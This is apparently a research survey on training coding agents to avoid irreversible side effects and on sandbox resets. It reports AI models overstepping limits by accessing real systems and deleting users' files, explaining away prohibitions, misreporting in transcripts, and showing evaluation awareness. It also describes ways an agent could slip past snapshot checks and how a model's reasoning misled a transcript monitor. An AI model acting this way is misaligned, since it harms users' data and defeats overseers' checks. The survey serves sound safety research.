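The penalty is λ × 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8λ. The last row adds to it even though free disk space makes rebuilding easier. Relative reachability counts only decreases, which here would give 0.7λ. Counting improvements seems odd, and it penalizes the careful agent too for freeing space. Turner and colleagues justify it with the case of an agent about to be shut down. Avoiding the shutdown increases what the agent can achieve later, so if only decreases counted, it could disable the off-switch without penalty.

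"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests its penalty in five small grids. In four of them, the agent should reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the other, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
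|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

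The design choices in the fourth and fifth rows explain both failures of relative reachability. The agent disabled the off-switch because the method penalized only decreases in reachability, and it put the vase back because of the method's baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the other choices, so the experiment is better evidence for those choices than for measuring utility instead of reachability.

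Attainable utility takes less computation than relative reachability, because it needs only one set of value estimates per auxiliary reward and doesn't compare every state with every other state. Five randomly generated rewards were enough to protect the crate. A file system has far more states than these grids, and random rewards over its states might rarely depend on the customer records, so a designer would probably base the rewards on realistic tasks.

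The full version also used a perfect model of the grid to look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step changed an auxiliary reward for staying on by 1. The change would have been 250 if the comparison had included the shutdown that would otherwise follow. A one-step comparison would also miss the effect of a command that schedules a deletion.

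### Learning what can be undone from the order of events

Both methods require an estimate of what an action makes impossible. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) estimates this from ordinary recordings of an agent's behaviour, without anyone labelling actions as reversible or irreversible. A classifier is trained to predict which of two moments from the same episode came first. If the agent often moves a file back and forth between two folders, the classifier can do no better than 50%. If moments when customers.db is in the folder always come before moments when it is missing, the classifier can be nearly certain of the order, which suggests that something irreversible happened in between.

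The estimate has two uses. The first is to subtract a penalty during training when the order of the states before and after an action is too predictable. The second is to block such actions, much as Leave No Trace does when the reset policy's value estimate is too low.

The experiments used simple control tasks and a puzzle. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and a fallen pole stays down. The agent learned to balance the pole from the penalty alone. In Turf, walking on the grass spoils it for good, and the agent learned to reach its goal without stepping on it. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck, adding the penalty improved the results of a standard learning algorithm. When the method blocks actions, the results depend heavily on its threshold, because a lenient one lets damage through and a strict one can keep the agent from its goal.

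The classifier learns what a particular policy tends to undo, which can differ from what can be undone. If the agent never restores backups, every deletion looks permanent to the classifier, including deletions of files with ten copies. If the agent never touches customers.db, its behavior provides no evidence about that file.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) replaces the classifier with a direct count. It estimates Φ(s, a), the probability that the agent returns to state s within K steps of taking action a there, and changes the reward to

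r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ(s, a))

An action that the agent reversed nine times out of ten receives a penalty of 0.1λ. The method keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair. A coding agent almost never sees the same disk contents twice, so the method would need some way to treat similar states as one.

### Keeping the reset out of the calculation

The methods need quite different things from the sandbox:

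| Method | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Snapshot comparison | Two snapshots and a list of allowed changes |
| Record of actions | A log of every change and a list of authorized ones |
| Relative reachability | A set of states, the routes between them and a simulation of inaction |
| Attainable utility | Auxiliary tasks, a value estimate for each and a do-nothing action |
| Order of events | Many episodes in which the agent sometimes undoes its actions |

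The last three all depend on which states can follow which, and the training system's reset can corrupt that information. If the recording joins one episode to the next, the reset looks like an ordinary step that restores every file.

In the three-state example, adding a reset step from "neither" back to "database and logs" makes every state reachable, so the penalty for wiping both falls from 2/3 to 0. Discounting barely helps, because with γ = 0.99 the penalty is still only about 0.007, a hundredth of what it would be without the reset.

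The designer must therefore treat the last state of an episode as having no next state. Krakovna and colleagues estimate reachability from the steps the agent takes, so the designer must leave out the jump from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. A classifier of event order should compare only moments within the same episode, as Grinsztajn and colleagues do. The designer should also exclude jumps made by a rewind command that exists in training but won't exist on the shop's real computer.

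Ignoring everything after the end of the episode also penalizes the agent for finishing the task. In Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after reaching the goal, because the episode is over. Finishing therefore gets the same penalty as destroying everything, the full λ. Since reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. For the disk task, the designer could instead estimate the auxiliary values as if work continued from the final state.

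### How large a penalty, and for what

Any of these penalties can make doing nothing the best choice, because an agent with no task reward to gain avoids every penalty by staying idle. Li and Shi (2026) demonstrated this in *RLVP* with a 30-billion-parameter theorem-proving model, which ended all three runs with a success rate of zero when trained on penalties alone. Even with a task reward, an agent can learn to stay idle on tasks it never solves, because the penalty is then the only reward that varies within a group of attempts at the same task.

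Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific harmful actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent penalized for useless steps can most easily avoid the penalty by taking no steps at all. They also reward the matching good behaviour, such as checking a condition before acting on it, and start with a few demonstrations so that the agent has tried that behaviour at least once.

A single penalty weight is rarely right for all actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can undo exactly, those it can compensate for with some loss, and those it can't compensate for at all. *POLAR* (2026) uses a similar scheme to score actions. It searches the available tools for a call that would reverse the action, gives partial credit for one that compensates with some loss, and gives zero to effects outside the system. *POLAR* uses the score to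 block risky calls, but a designer could also use it to set a penalty of λ times one minus the score. Renaming customers.db would then incur a small penalty, and emailing its contents to a stranger would incur the full λ.

The right penalty weight λ still depends on how much the agent gains by causing damage, and that gain changes as the agent learns. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises the weight after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one until harm occurs at a chosen rate. However, it makes these adjustments while a trained model selects actions, not during training.

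### Changes that escape the comparison

An agent that deletes customers.db can get past a comparison of file names by leaving an empty file with the same name, but comparing the files' contents would reveal the change. The agent could also schedule the deletion for after the second snapshot. The designer can catch this by letting the sandbox run for a while without the agent.

Rules that prevent false penalties can also let harmful actions go unpenalized. If the comparison ignores tmp/ because builds leave files there, the agent could move backups into tmp/ before a later check takes its first snapshot, or store copies of customer records there without penalty. Ignoring only the specific files that a reference solution creates reduces this risk.

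Like other checks, the comparison should run outside the sandbox and disregard what the agent reports. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, some runs in one family of models read like refusals although the agent had changed the records. A verifier that read only the transcript would have passed those runs. The researchers had expected this pattern across models, but the other models they tested openly reported completing the work in most of their damaging runs.

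Replacing the comparison with a language model that judges whether the agent was careful doesn't remove the problem. Li and Shi warn that the agent then learns to satisfy the judge.

### Use with language-model agents

Few experiments have trained language-model agents with penalties of this kind. Kovalenko and Redchych observe that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents at evaluation time. The closest experiment is by Li and Shi, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent types commands into a real container. A rule engine checked each command against the state of the files and penalized destructive commands, such as dropping a database. The penalty applied to the text of the offending command, so there was no need to work out which of 50 commands caused a loss. The table gives averages over five runs.

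| Training | Tasks solved | Violations per episode | Productive actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 12.2% | 3.71 | About 4 |
| Task reward and penalty | 9.7% | 0.66 | About 13 |

The penalized model didn't become passive, and the difference in tasks solved was within the variation between runs. But both models failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would make a model that often succeeds solve fewer tasks. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand, which makes the method closer to a list of forbidden commands than to relative reachability. In a separate set of file tasks, three general rules based on the type of each tool and its error codes trained the model almost as efficiently as the handwritten rules, so some of that work may be avoidable.

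Other training methods use parts of this approach. *StateForge* (2026) computes its reward from the differences between the initial and final states, and gives credit for a required change only if the agent made it with the correct value. A designer could use the same list of differences to penalize changes that were not required.

Kovalenko and Redchych labelled every tool in a simulated office by whether its effects could be undone, and required the agent to get the user's confirmation before using a destructive one. They trained small models on examples of correct behaviour. Adding training that made specific bad actions less likely did not improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. The training used fixed examples rather than the trial and error of reinforcement learning, so this finding doesn't contradict the TerminalBench result. The models also tended to associate asking for confirmation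 with particular tool names, and lost much of the habit when they were moved to an online shop with tools they had never seen.

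## Behaviour when agents expect a reset and when none will come

Penalties, later subtasks and simulated users can all make a deletion have consequences inside a training sandbox. A deployed agent works on computers that nobody will restore, so the caution it learns in training has to carry over. Training may instead teach the agent to be careful where a setting looks real and careless where it looks like a sandbox. Such an agent could do well in every realistic test and still delete a real database on a computer that resembled a sandbox.

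### The probability that a loss is real

Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that deleting a file would cause a lasting loss. Let L be the cost of that loss and c the reward the agent saves by not checking. Deletion looks worthwhile when

pL < c

In the disk task, c = 0.04. The table uses made-up values of L, in the same units as the reward. A negative number in the last column means that deleting without checking is the better choice.

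| File | L | Agent deletes if it puts p below | Expected net cost of deleting if p is really 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build cache | 0.1 | 40% | −0.03 |
| Recent logs | 1 | 4% | 0.06 |
| Customer database | 100 | 0.04% | 9.96 |

If p is the probability that an action has real consequences and L is the loss when it does, an error in p changes the expected loss by L times the error, so errors matter most when L is large. A large L also gives some protection, because an agent that is 99% sure it is in a sandbox would still check before deleting the database. But an agent that concludes that nothing around it is real has set p to zero, so L has no effect on its decision.

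An agent can behave this way without doing any arithmetic. Suppose half of the training sandboxes contain the shop and its simulated developer, and the verifier subtracts 0.5 if the database is missing. The other half are bare containers with the same files but no penalty. With the returns from the earlier examples, checking has an advantage of +1 in an evenly split group at the shop, and deletion has the same advantage in a bare container. A model that can tell the two settings apart earns the most reward by checking at the shop and deleting in the bare containers. Raising the penalty at the shop doesn't change this, because deletion still earns more in the bare containers.

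Real computers share many features with sandboxes. Companies run live services in containers, and a folder named "test" may hold the only copy of a file.

### Claims of simulation during training

In a 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic searched its Claude models' reinforcement learning for episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated. About 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes fit that description. They clustered in computer-use tasks where flaws in the environment made the intended solution unavailable. In some of these episodes, the model reset other accounts' data.

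The model was right that these websites and applications were simulated. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would make p too low on a real computer.

The training data don't show that rewards strengthened the habit. Within the affected families of tasks, its frequency fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, the rate was 0.022% late in training. A model could also have learned to suspect simulations from its earlier training on text, or it could invoke the idea only when a task has no honest solution.

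### When the systems were real

The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.

Anthropic at first explained the incidents largely by the models' mistaken belief that their targets were part of the simulation. It later concluded that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. The researchers restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did,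 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In another test, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the outputs came from a real system. The original model's pursuit of the task may therefore have shaped its estimate of p, rather than the reverse. Giving an agent better evidence does little if the agent interprets all of it as a reason to continue.

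The four models described their situations differently:

| Model | What it said about the systems | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, and later real | It stopped on recognizing a real target, but usually continued when researchers replayed that moment |
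| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Signs of reality had no effect, while signs that it lacked permission did |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, never simulated | Not tested |

The result for Opus 4.7 limits how much the formula can explain. In replays, it acted against the real system about 69% of the time. The rate was 67% with an added record that showed an established business, 23% with a notice prohibiting access (mostly harmless reading), and zero with a firm note from the operator. Opus 4.7 already put p near 1 and was wrong about whether it had permission, so a more realistic environment would not have restrained it.

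### Reproducing the belief in simulation

To study the pattern beyond a few transcripts, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation and ran them with several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors.

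Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to act harmfully once they had. The newer models therefore differed from Mythos 5 both in their estimate of p and in what they did when that estimate was low.

Anthropic is cautious about extending these results to the real world, because the models were right that the reproductions were simulations. A model that did harm only when it correctly recognized a simulation would be safe on a real computer. Mythos 5 had claimed to be in a simulation when it wasn't, but the reproductions can't show whether the newer models would do the same. An automated auditor also adapted each scenario to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

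A model's claim to be in a simulation can also mislead the systems that supervise it. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, leaving only its instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A verifier that uses a language model should therefore disregard the agent's reasoning as well as its final report.

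### Tests with synthetic back ends and replayed transcripts

Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe two kinds of tests for destructive behaviour. Some connect the agent's tools to a synthetic back end, which imitates a real system's responses so that nothing of value is at risk. Others cut off a recorded coding session partway and sample what a new model does next.

A synthetic back end lets researchers follow a loss from the first command to the agent's final report, but an invented response can reveal that the agent is being tested. A replayed session is harder to recognize as a test because it begins with a realistic history. However, another model made all the earlier choices, and the new model might never have reached that position by itself.

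The assessment of the incidents used both approaches to study related behaviour. In simulated software, data and operations tasks that an agent couldn't complete without crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Recklessness towards possibly real infrastructure therefore extended beyond cybersecurity exercises.

Replays of the incident transcripts gave a less consistent ranking. The table shows how often each model declined to proceed on the next turn, with approximate figures:

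| Model | From the Mythos 5 transcript | From the internal research model's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% |

Opus 5 always declined in one transcript and almost never in the other. A developer who replayed only the first would have had no warning of how the model behaved in the second. Anthropic also notes that sampling a single turn doesn't reliably predict how a model would behave from the start of a task. The earlier comparison from the system card on Claude Mythos Preview measured deletion directly, but none of these figures does.

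### GPT-5.6's deletions in July 2026

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, users began to report losses that no reset would undo. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three developers' accounts. One said the model had completed the task correctly, then started a cleanup that destroyed data. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, developers lost entire production databases, and one lost nearly everything on his Mac.

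Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex, investigated what he called a handful of reports. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he said that the deletions most commonly occurred when users had given the model full access to their computer and turned off both the sandbox and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands. GPT-5.6 had tried to point HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

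This explanation doesn't involve a belief in a reset. A model that thinks it is removing a temporary folder has underestimated L, whatever it thinks about p. Resets could still have contributed, because the home folder in a training container often holds nothing the verifier needs and is restored for the next episode, so training would do little to correct the same mistake. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention this possibility. A deleted home folder also doesn't obviously account for the lost production databases.

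OpenAI had seen related behaviour on its own staff's machines before the release. In one case from the model's system card, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. The agent seems to have been wrong about what it had permission to delete, much as Opus 4.7 was wrong about its target. OpenAI had also found that instructions to be especially persistent made such behaviour worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

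The fixes mostly limited what a mistaken command could do:

- In July, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission settings and extra safeguards in the software around it, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports.
- By August, Codex checked the target of every deletion command before running it, and users could no longer switch on full access by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).
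- An unsigned item, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI used further reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour. This is unconfirmed.

Software that checks the target of a command works whether or not the agent thinks the computer is real. But the check doesn't show whether the user wanted a deletion, and it protects only people who use the software.

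Users of other models have reported similar losses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another accident involving a variable, in which Claude Opus 4.8 deleted a developer's real files during a test. After OpenAI's August fixes, a user called lasertiger blamed GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in damage in an unverified account, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*.

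### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. Two sets of tests concern destructive actions. The first gave the models tasks in realistic office applications. Ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files made mistakes easy, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must ask for the user's approval.

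The second was a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, in which each model wrote a new final turn for 54,218 past tasks. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
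|---|---|---|
| Destructive outcomes at the office, no confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive outcomes at the office, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All misaligned outcomes at the office, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes at the office, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Coding tasks with a flag at level 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| Coding tasks with stated evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

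The confirmation policy alone reduced Sol's rate of destructive outcomes to zero, so part of Astra's advantage is that it behaves well without the policy. Severe flags were rare for both models in the coding simulation, at 0.135% of tasks for Sol (73) and 0.063% for Astra (34). These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the difference doesn't show how many deletions Astra avoided.

### Why evaluation awareness complicates these results

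Evaluation awareness is an agent's stated or inferred belief that someone is testing or training it rather than using it for real work. This belief could bias a test in either direction. An agent may behave better than it would at work if it expects a grade, or worse if it thinks nothing is real and so sees almost no chance of lasting harm. OpenAI notes that good behaviour may not reflect true alignment, and that careless behaviour may come from mistaking a real setting for a toy environment.

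Stated awareness can't easily explain the whole difference between Sol's 73 severe flags and Astra's 34. If both models misbehaved equally often when unaware and never when aware, and awareness was unrelated to how tempting a task was, Astra would have received about 68 flags. But flagged tasks are a tiny share of the total, and awareness could be concentrated in them. To address this, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set.

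That comparison excludes only the transcripts in which a model wrote that it suspected a test, so those in which it suspected one without writing so remain. According to the same system card, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The higher figure for Astra could therefore be an underestimate, and the transcripts don't show by how much.

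OpenAI considers another measure more informative. It showed a language model the original transcript and Astra's simulated continuation, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation was quite convincing, at least to that judge, but Astra may detect signs that the judge missed.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

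By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute found misbehaviour that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation might explain. In simulated cybersecurity exercises that didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra took harmful actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra took these actions only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. The institute was still running experiments to test this.

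### Making sandboxes more realistic

An agent that couldn't distinguish a sandbox from a real computer would have no cue to behave differently when a reset is coming. OpenAI's coding simulation came close to such a sandbox, with real tasks and the ability to run code in reconstructed workspaces. Even so, Astra's awareness rate in the simulation was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic.

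Small details are hard to make realistic. Anthropic gives the example of messages that are supposed to come from people but were written by a language model and read that way. As models get better at noticing such details, realism that fools one generation may not fool the next.

Making the shop more realistic also addresses only half of the problem in the worked example, because the agent still learns from the bare containers that deletion is harmless when a setting looks artificial. The designer can instead apply the penalty of 0.5 in both settings, which probably takes less work than achieving perfect realism. Checking then has an advantage of +1 whether or not the agent recognizes the sandbox, so the agent's estimate of p no longer affects its reward.

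Some folders really are disposable, and an agent that always checks will waste effort on them. The designer could identify these folders in the instructions, but should make the instructions wrong in some episodes and put contrary evidence on the disk. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

### Instructions to treat consequences as real

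Developers can also tell the agent not to rely on p. Anthropic does this in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its models to act and which it uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude to be slow to decide that a situation isn't real, to think about what would be at stake if it were real, and to lean towards caution. It also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing to consult a person is most likely to be worth the delay.

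This amounts to setting p = 1 in the formula, so the agent deletes without checking only when L is below c. In the disk task, the agent would check even the build cache, where L is 0.1. If p is really 10%, that check wastes 0.03 on average, while checking the customer database avoids an expected net loss of 9.96. The waste becomes large only if the agent spends most of its time on files of little value.

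Explicit instructions change behaviour. The confirmation policy more than halved Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes in office work. When the UK institute's exercise more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra's harmful samples fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. But both instructions told the agent what it was allowed to do, and neither told it to treat its surroundings as real. Models can more easily argue their way around an instruction about reality. Anthropic found models explaining away evidence that a target was real, and even redefining explicit prohibitions to exclude their own actions. Training can also weaken an instruction's effect if breaking it earns more reward, as Shen's experiments with request limits showed.

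### Training on reasons

An agent that understands why losing a database matters might protect databases in settings it has never seen. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested a version of this idea on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the two tasks were quite different. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits.

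For the disk task, this suggests that training on thousands of sandboxes where a customers.db file is at risk might mainly teach an agent to recognize that kind of sandbox. Adding examples in which the agent explains to a user why a file with no backup deserves care could help it generalize. However, the experiments concerned ethical dilemmas rather than lost files, and a model that gives sound advice about backups can still delete a home folder by mistake if it doesn't know what its command will delete.

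Training models to stop when they are blocked may also help. Anthropic modified existing tasks so that a legitimate obstacle made them impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The researchers compared the final Mythos 5 model with a version trained on more of these environments, both starting from the same mid-training checkpoint. A grader scored how far each model explained away rules and evidence in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The mean score was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the final model and 2.8 for the version with the extra environments.

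Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of the final Mythos 5 because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the model more usable without them. The company now considers this a mistake and doubts that the environments caused much laziness. Designers who penalize deletion will face a similar choice, because users notice an agent that stops too often long before they notice one that would have destroyed something.

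### Separating the effect of resets

None of these results isolates the effect of resets. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their data, rewards and safety training as well as in how their sandboxes treat lost files. A statement that an environment is simulated is also different from a belief that someone will restore it. An agent could think that a database is real but backed up nightly, or that it is fake but still needed for later tasks.

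A controlled experiment would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train copy A on tasks where deletion costs nothing and the reset restores every file, and copy B on the same tasks with a penalty for lost data. They would then give both copies the disk task in identical containers. Half of the containers would carry a notice that the machine returns to its starting state every night, and half a notice that it has no backup. If d is the share of attempts in which a copy deletes the database, the effect of interest is

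(d_A,restored − d_A,permanent) − (d_B,restored − d_B,permanent)

Suppose copy A deletes the database in 40% of attempts when it expects a restoration and 10% when it doesn't, while copy B does so in 15% and 5%. Expecting a restoration raises the deletion rate by 30 percentage points for copy A and 10 for copy B. The 20-point difference would mean that deleting without consequences had taught copy A to rely on restoration. The shop would care more about the 10% and the 5%, because they apply when the loss is permanent.

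The notice about the missing backup would be false, since the researchers would discard every container afterwards. A copy that realised this would delete the database as often as if it expected the files to be restored, so the experiment would understate the effect of expecting a reset. The researchers could check for this by asking each copy, in a separate branch of the same episode, whether it expects the files to be restored.
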